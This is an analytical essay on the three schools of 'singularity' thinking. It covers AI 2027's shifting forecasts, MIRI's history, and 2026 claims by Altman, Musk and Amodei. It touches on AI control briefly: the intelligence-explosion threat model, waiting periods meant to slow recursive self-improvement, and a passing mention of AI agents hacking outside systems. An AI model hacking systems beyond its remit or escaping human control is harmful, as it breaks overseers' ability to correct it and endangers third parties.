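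It is also a story, and adding details makes a story less likely to come true. Twenty independent details that are each 90% likely have only a 12% chance of all being right. Eli Lifland, another author, said in AXRP's podcast episode *50* (2026) that they wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and that he thought specific hypotheses were valuable even when any particular one was unlikely. A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* found the title odd because the project's forecasters gave median dates of 2028, 2030 or 2033 for an AI that programs better than any human. Someone explained in reply that 2027 was roughly the *most likely* single year. Both can be true, since a forecaster who allows for very long delays will have a median later than the most likely date.

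The group's dates have since moved a long way, both earlier and later. It now uses several milestones. AI reaches the *automated coder* milestone when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. It reaches the *superhuman AI researcher* milestone when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have the world's best human team working without AI.

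The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) made its median date for fully automated coding three to five years later. Isshiki, the editor of a Japanese technology site, gives the new dates in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (2026) and attributes the delay to shortages of electricity, data centres and chips, but the project attributes it mainly to improvements in how it modelled the automation of AI research. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the dates earlier, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved them much earlier still in November.

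| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superintelligence by early 2028, in the scenario |
| December 2025 | Automated coder in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034, in the model; late 2029 for the coder, in Kokotajlo's own view |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | Even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 (all the authors) |

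The August update shows how the trend part works. Its favourite method uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. If the uplift $u$ is 1, AI makes no difference, so the authors extrapolate $u - 1$:

$$u(t) = 1 + (u_0 - 1)\,2^{t/d}$$

Kokotajlo estimated that AI currently speeds up programmers by a factor $u_0$ of 2 and that $u-1$ doubles every five months, and he thought an automated coder would correspond to a speedup of 20. Growing $u-1$ from 1 to 19 takes about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. If the current speedup is only 1.2, the date moves to May 2029. If the speedup is 2 but the doubling time $d$ is 3.6 months, as surveys of Anthropic's employees suggest, the date moves to November 2027.

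Two other methods, based on METR's time horizons and on company revenue, gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be more confident. But he had guessed the inputs for all three, and the update says the authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

After the automated coder stage, the forecasters switch to a model in which AI speeds up its own development. They use it more as a starting point for guesses than as a formula for a date, and they adjust its results by judgement. Lifland made the later stages faster because the model leaves out robots and better chips. Brendan Halstead gave a 25% chance that unknown delays would make the next stage take at least six months, and in most of his simulations he also imposed a maximum of two, five or ten years. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

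Checking the scenario against events also mixes the two kinds of forecast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to 75%. At 65%, the 21 months between the scenario's publication and January 2027 become 32, so the takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. This calculation stretches the whole calendar evenly, but a feedback loop need not run at 65% of its predicted speed just because the trend before it did. If the loop is weaker than expected, it might never take off. Lifland and Kokotajlo note that the calendar could stretch further because they expect computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly.

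The November update followed METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had about doubled. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up, which puts this measure five months *ahead* of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

They responded by keeping only the simulated futures that matched it. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those futures was February 2027. A simpler extrapolation, without further acceleration from automation, gave July or September. The gap comes partly from the feedback loop and partly from the model's higher estimate of how good AI already is at choosing research directions. When they also required a 1.2-times speed-up in May 2026, the model's dates became later.

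Filtering makes the forecast depend on the most unusual futures in the original model. This corrects the forecast if the model gave the right futures too low a probability, but it keeps the wrong futures if the observed speed-up is too high. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true increase in pace could be 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in the period METR used for comparison. At the bottom of METR's range, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2 times. Lifland and colleagues may still be right about 2027, but their model's forecast for next year deserves limited trust because the model so recently assigned a low probability to present conditions.

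*AI 2027* therefore supports the core claim of accelerating change better than the strong claim. It forecast the general direction of progress well, including the spread of coding agents in early 2026. But the expected date of automated coding moved by years and back again within 19 months, which falls well short of the "fair precision" in Yudkowsky's wording of the strong claim. The date became hard to forecast before any superhuman mind appeared, partly because the feedback loop had already started to affect the trend.

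### Is three the right number?

Yudkowsky left out the Extropian definition, the moment of fastest development, because he saw no consequences. Yet Sandberg provides an argument for such a moment. Suppose there are only $K$ useful facts about nature and they become harder to find as fewer remain. Knowledge $X$ might then grow as

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = r(K - X)X$$

where $r$ is a growth rate, not the returns to research. Growth is nearly exponential at first, fastest when half the facts are known, and slower from then on. The consequence is important, because anyone who extrapolates from the midpoint will expect far too much. Modis based a research programme on this idea. His forecasts were often poor, but that is a different fault from having no argument.

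There is also an argument for expecting the complexity disaster on Sandberg's list. Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues found that wealth and innovation grow more than proportionally with the size of a city. In their model, the city then grows so fast that it runs out of resources and collapses unless a major innovation resets the process. The larger the city, the sooner it needs the next innovation. For example, if output grows with the 1.2th power of population, a city 32 times as large has half as much time between innovations. Like Kurzweil, they expect innovations to arrive faster and faster, but they think a society that misses one will collapse.

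Sandberg's list also includes the emergence of superintelligence as a separate item, which Yudkowsky's lacks. Someone who expects superintelligence to arrive through slow, steady progress and to behave fairly predictably therefore belongs to none of Yudkowsky's schools, even though they expect the most important event in human history.

Another objection is that hardly anyone belongs to just one school. Vinge and Kurzweil each used ideas from all three, and *AI 2027* does too. This is less surprising if the theses answer different questions, because one person can then have an opinion on all of them. Accelerating change is about how fast technology develops, the intelligence explosion is about what might drive that development, and the unpredictability thesis is about how much we can know of the result.

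The division into three schools is therefore useful for keeping theses apart, but people don't fall neatly into three camps. Without the division, someone could mistake a chart of computer prices for evidence of a runaway, or think that doubts about Kurzweil's dates refute Good. But it does little to sort out the main disagreements of 2026. Yudkowsky and Hanson both expect machine minds to make growth much faster, but they disagree about whether one project would leave the rest of the world behind. Davidson and Thorstad disagree about whether research gets harder too quickly for a loop to sustain itself. Sandberg's further distinctions between local and global change, and between fast and slow change, are more useful for these disputes than the names of the schools.

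## How the schools became organisations and what happened to the word

In the 1990s much of the argument about the Singularity took place on mailing lists, especially the Extropians' list. The Extropians defined the Singularity as the moment of fastest technological development, but list members didn't keep to that definition. During the 1998 debate there, Yudkowsky listed unknowability, greater-than-human intelligence, a change in the basic rules, and positive feedback as the four features of his version. This combined ideas from different schools, a practice he criticised nine years later as "Singularity paste".

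Yudkowsky also told Hanson that they were arguing about different things. Hanson wanted to examine an idea of Vinge's, whereas Yudkowsky regarded the Singularity as "a real event that happens to a civilization" and thought Vinge had noticed it rather than invented it. Someone who thinks this way has less reason to refine the definition and more reason to try to influence the event.

### From a mailing list to an institute

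On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky posted *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) to the Extropians and two other lists. In it he proposed writing a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself until it was more intelligent. He wanted it finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He set these dates in response to a danger, rather than by extrapolating a curve. He feared that nanotechnology, the engineering of matter atom by atom, would soon make it possible to wipe out humanity, and he hoped that a superhuman mind could prevent this if it came first.

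Some parts of the plan have held up better than others. Yudkowsky thought AI should start by helping programmers find bugs, because the savings would attract an industry whose work would then improve the AI. Coding agents have since done something like this. He also wanted rich supporters in Silicon Valley and no interference from politicians. If governments tried to regulate AI, he wanted supporters to oppose the rules and, if that failed, evade them. By 2025 he was asking governments to stop the development of superintelligence worldwide.

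Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 with Sabine Atkins and Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur he had met on the Extropians' list. An early announcement, which survives as Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, gives the Singularity Institute's long-term purpose as "to directly implement the Singularity" by building a seed AI. "Singularity" here plainly means the intelligence explosion.

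The Institute cared about safety almost from the start, but it also meant to build the machine itself, and soon. The same announcement lists "Friendly AI", the design of benevolent goals, among its research topics. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the mission on its tax forms from 2000 to 2006 was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky came to realize that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, which made haste look far more dangerous.

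By 2010 the Institute's aim had changed. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that it wanted to reduce the risk of a catastrophe resulting from an intelligence explosion. They gave no date for such an explosion, and they suspected that AI would need new ideas about software more than faster hardware.

Their approach also required the strong unpredictability thesis to be false. They used Deep Blue to argue that, although nobody could guarantee what a superintelligence would achieve, it might be possible to guarantee what it was *trying* to achieve. Yet in the paper's abstract, they wrote that later authors had called Good's explosion "the Singularity", and they cited Vinge and Kurzweil as examples. Yudkowsky's own Institute was thus merging the schools again three years after he had separated them.

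### The Summits and the sale of the name

The Institute held a Singularity Summit every year from 2006 to 2012. These conferences promoted no single meaning of "singularity", and their talks covered both smooth curves of technological progress and runaway machines. Kurzweil gave the main talk at the first Summit, at Stanford, where Yudkowsky and Bostrom also spoke. At the 2007 Summit, Omohundro presented his work on self-improving AI.

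This brought the Institute attention, but people often misunderstood what it stood for. The science writer John Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008 and later admitted, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that the interview went badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil. People who followed the Institute more closely understood it better. The charity evaluator GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) describes the Institute's mission as lowering the risks of AI that far exceeds human abilities.

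Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University in 2008. It does not grant ordinary degrees. Its original mission was to prepare leaders to apply "exponentially advancing technologies" to humanity's great problems, and it sold courses to executives and entrepreneurs. This form of accelerating change suits business planning because companies can plan around a smooth trend more easily than around an unknowable future.

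Singularity University bought the Summit in December 2012, and the Institute agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two. MIRI (2013) announced the new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, at the end of January. Its market research had found that researchers could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", so it chose one that reveals little. Some readers suspected the Institute also wanted to shed the old name's embarrassing associations. The remark about partisanship suggests they were at least partly right.

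The Institute's work changed along with its name. It had already passed its rationality training courses to another nonprofit, and MIRI (2013) described its new website as reflecting a shift away from "movement-building". Kurzweil's side kept the word "singularity", while those who worried about an intelligence explosion increasingly used other terms.

### Why alignment researchers dropped the word

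AISafety.info, an introductory site about the risks of AI, notes that people have used "singularity" inconsistently and that the alignment community (researchers who try to make AI pursue the goals people intend) no longer uses it much. In his interview with Horgan after the name change, Yudkowsky said he had stopped using the term because it had become a "suitcase word" with too many incompatible meanings. Bostrom also set the word aside in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), because people used it in so many senses and because it had taken on almost millenarian associations with technological utopia.

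By then Yudkowsky disagreed with Kurzweil about more than labels. He told Horgan that Moore's law could not be used to predict when AI would arrive, and that the first superhuman minds were unlikely to come from humans merging with machines. He also thought the changes between 1930 and 1970 had been bigger than those between 1970 and 2010. That view is hard to reconcile with the core claim of accelerating change, which he had said in 2007 supported his own core claim. It does not weaken the case for an intelligence explosion, which doesn't depend on past trends.

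The replacement terms separate ideas that "singularity" had lumped together. An "intelligence explosion" is a cause, AI building smarter AI. "Takeoff" is the transition to superintelligence, which may be hard (fast and sudden) or soft (gradual), and "superintelligence" is the result. Separate terms make it easier to discuss one of these without assuming the others. According to AISafety.info, an intelligence explosion and a hard takeoff can each happen without the other. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, for example, considers an intelligence explosion very likely but predicts a slow takeoff. Yudkowsky has come to think that ordinary improvements by human engineers might cause a sudden leap before any AI has improved itself.

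These terms have weaknesses too. Christiano's "slow" takeoff ends in hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity on paper, so it is slow only compared with the takeoff Yudkowsky expects. None of the three terms covers the unpredictability thesis. The "Singularity" entry on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, still lists all three schools, but adds that people on the forum mostly mean the intelligence explosion.

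### Is the Singularity a religion for engineers?

Yudkowsky aimed his complaint about a "fourth meaning", in which the Singularity is just geek religion, at people who had picked up the idea third-hand. Some scholars who had studied the arguments compared them with religion more carefully. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology, found in Moravec and Kurzweil much of the structure of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. In both, people are alienated from the present world, a radically better one is about to replace it, and they will enter the new world in new and purified bodies. In "Software Immortals" (2012), the philosopher Diane Proudfoot compared the hope of surviving death as software with older beliefs in an afterlife, and questioned whether a copy of someone's mind would be the same person.

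The critics' comparison with religion had some basis. In its 2001 announcement, the Institute said it was beginning to "evangelize" Friendly AI, and *The Plan to Singularity* has a section called "Transcendence". But the comparison fits some ideas much better than others. Kurzweil's forecast that people will merge with machines and escape death has a lot in common with a promise of salvation, while an estimate of the returns to research does not, even when someone uses it to argue for an intelligence explosion.

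Horgan put a harsher version of this criticism to Yudkowsky, calling the Singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy that distracts people from climate change, war and inequality. Yudkowsky replied that nobody can forecast facts by psychoanalysing the people who believe in them. However childish it may be to believe in goblins in the closet, he said, one has to open the door to find out whether they are there. He argued that some people will be escapists whether an AI's improvements to itself would rapidly accelerate or peter out, and that which of these happens depends on the nature of algorithms.

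Yudkowsky suggested ways to find partial evidence. If being human kept designers from pushing a machine past the human level, he would have expected chess programs to show diminishing returns beyond that level, and they did not. This is decent evidence against a barrier at the human level, but much weaker evidence about self-improvement, because people improved the programs. He also granted that there might be no intelligence explosion, in which case his Institute's work would have been unnecessary.

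His reply is right about the Singularity but doesn't fully address its believers. If some people would expect a superintelligence whatever the evidence, their confidence is no reason for anyone else to expect one. The charge that their belief is religious is therefore a good reason to discount enthusiasm, including that of investors and founders, and to examine the arguments directly, but it cannot show that the arguments are wrong. The complaint about distraction also depends on whether the arguments are right, because preparing for a superintelligence wastes effort only if none is likely to come.

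Pessimists have recently been accused of religious thinking too. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei warned against "doomerism", by which he partly meant a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about AI risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, called this an ad hominem attack. Mowshowitz has a point about the label, but Amodei also accused these people of demanding extreme actions without enough evidence. That is an objection to their arguments, and it would be a serious one if he could show it was true.

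### One essay, three meanings

The word came back into fashion through the heads of AI companies. Altman, in *The Gentle Singularity*, a short essay of June 2025 by the chief executive of OpenAI, drew on all three schools:

| Altman's phrase | School | What it implies if taken literally |
|---|---|---|
| "We are past the event horizon" | Unpredictability thesis | Nobody can foresee what comes next |
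| "it's one smooth curve" | Accelerating change | What comes next continues a known trend |
| "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" | Intelligence explosion | The trend will steepen as AI does more of the research |

Altman can't be using "event horizon" in Vinge's sense of a limit on prediction, because in the same essay he suggests that robots able to do real-world tasks may arrive in 2027 and writes that most of the path ahead is "now lit". He probably meant that there is no turning back, as with anything that crosses a black hole's horizon. Fortune (2025) gave the phrase a third meaning, reporting that humanity had passed the event horizon "at which AI begins to improve itself". That reading combines the first and third rows of the table. Altman was more careful, distinguishing the use of AI tools to help build better AI from an AI rewriting its own code autonomously.

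The smooth curve could also mislead readers. Altman argues that exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, so living through the singularity should feel manageable. A plain exponential does look the same from every point, but Altman also imagines AI doing a decade's worth of research in a month, 120 times the old pace, and a curve that steepens like that does not. Even a smooth curve would not show that the outcome will be good. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz objected that Altman's essay tries to convince people that everything will be fine when the default is that it won't be.

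### Announcements that it has arrived

In July 2026 Altman went further, telling a podcast that "we're now, like, in the singularity". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) defines the milestone as the point where AI can improve itself, but that definition is the reporter's. In the quoted remarks, Altman says only that this is the moment he and his colleagues used to talk about at lunch. A reader of the article could easily conclude that OpenAI had announced a self-improving AI.

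*马斯克和奥尔特曼达成共识* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that Altman thought AI could automate about 30–40% of the work people do now and was driving the largest economic change since the industrial revolution. Both claims are about the speed and size of change. The report then defines the singularity as AI improving itself faster than people can monitor and control it, and credits this idea to Kurzweil in 2005. This definition is much closer to Good's idea than to Kurzweil's own, but adds a worry about control.

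Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, also declared in July that we were in the singularity. He did so again on 22 November, two days after an Anthropic researcher announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that Musk wrote that superintelligence had undeniably arrived and welcomed everyone to the singularity. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself everywhere, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours.

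Musk's usage is closer to the bare "emergence of superintelligence" on Sandberg's list than to any of Yudkowsky's schools. It also needs a weaker definition of superintelligence than Good's, since one remarkable proof does not show that a machine surpasses people at everything. LeCun's examples test the breadth of AI's abilities, but they don't rule out an intelligence explosion, because a machine that could not drive might still be excellent at AI research.

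Other writers combine the founders' views instead of the word's meanings. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?*, an essay from autumn 2026, presents Vinge as inspired by von Neumann's remark and as predicting machines that would set off Good's explosion. Vinge did draw on Good, but he distinguished his view from von Neumann's. The essay offers two kinds of evidence that the singularity may be near: AI's growing share of programming, and incidents in which AI agents hacked outside systems. Only the first is relevant to the feedback loop. The incidents are evidence that companies have trouble controlling their systems, which would be alarming even if AI never improved further.

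### A government renames AI

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The controls cover dangers from models that companies are now training and deploying, such as cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons.

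The accord's title follows a change in official terminology and doesn't show that the signatories thought superintelligence existed or was about to. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, Trump signed an order the same day as the accord telling the government to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes his reason, that "super is the best word of all and it's the simplest".

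In this usage "super intelligence" is a new name for AI in general, and it belongs to none of the three schools. Alignment researchers had adopted "superintelligence" partly because it was more precise than "singularity". If the official usage spreads, they may need another word for a mind far beyond any human's.

### A speed limit on the feedback loop

Amodei's recent essays are easier to classify. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He called this recursive self-improvement and said it was starting to happen across the industry. The argument comes from the intelligence-explosion school, with accelerating change as the result. He also feared that the process could outrun people's ability to understand AI systems,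 which is close to Vinge's milder claim. He puts the three schools' ideas in a sensible causal order.

As Amodei describes it, "recursive self-improvement" requires only that AI contribute substantially to better AI, though a reader might still take the term to mean that a runaway has begun. He also believes that companies and governments can choose the pace, which conflicts with Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

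The distinction is clearer in his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November. He proposed laws that would include speed limits to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement. As a first step, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on improving future models. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

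In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) found the 14 days absurdly short. He assumed, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of a runaway from a critical level of capability. On that assumption, the promise would add 84 days in total, and the proposed law would add 12 to 18 months.

Parekh's newsletter illustrates the plan with a picture of Amodei lowering control rods into a reactor, but the comparison is inexact. The rod in Fermi's pile lowered k, whereas a waiting period mainly lengthens each generation and leaves k about the same. If a generation takes three months, a 14-day wait makes it at most 15% longer, while a wait of 60 to 90 days makes it between two-thirds longer and twice as long. The real delay would probably be shorter because earlier models could keep working on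 the research during the wait. A self-sustaining loop would keep growing under either rule, but safety researchers and outside evaluators would have more time to study each model before it helped build the next.
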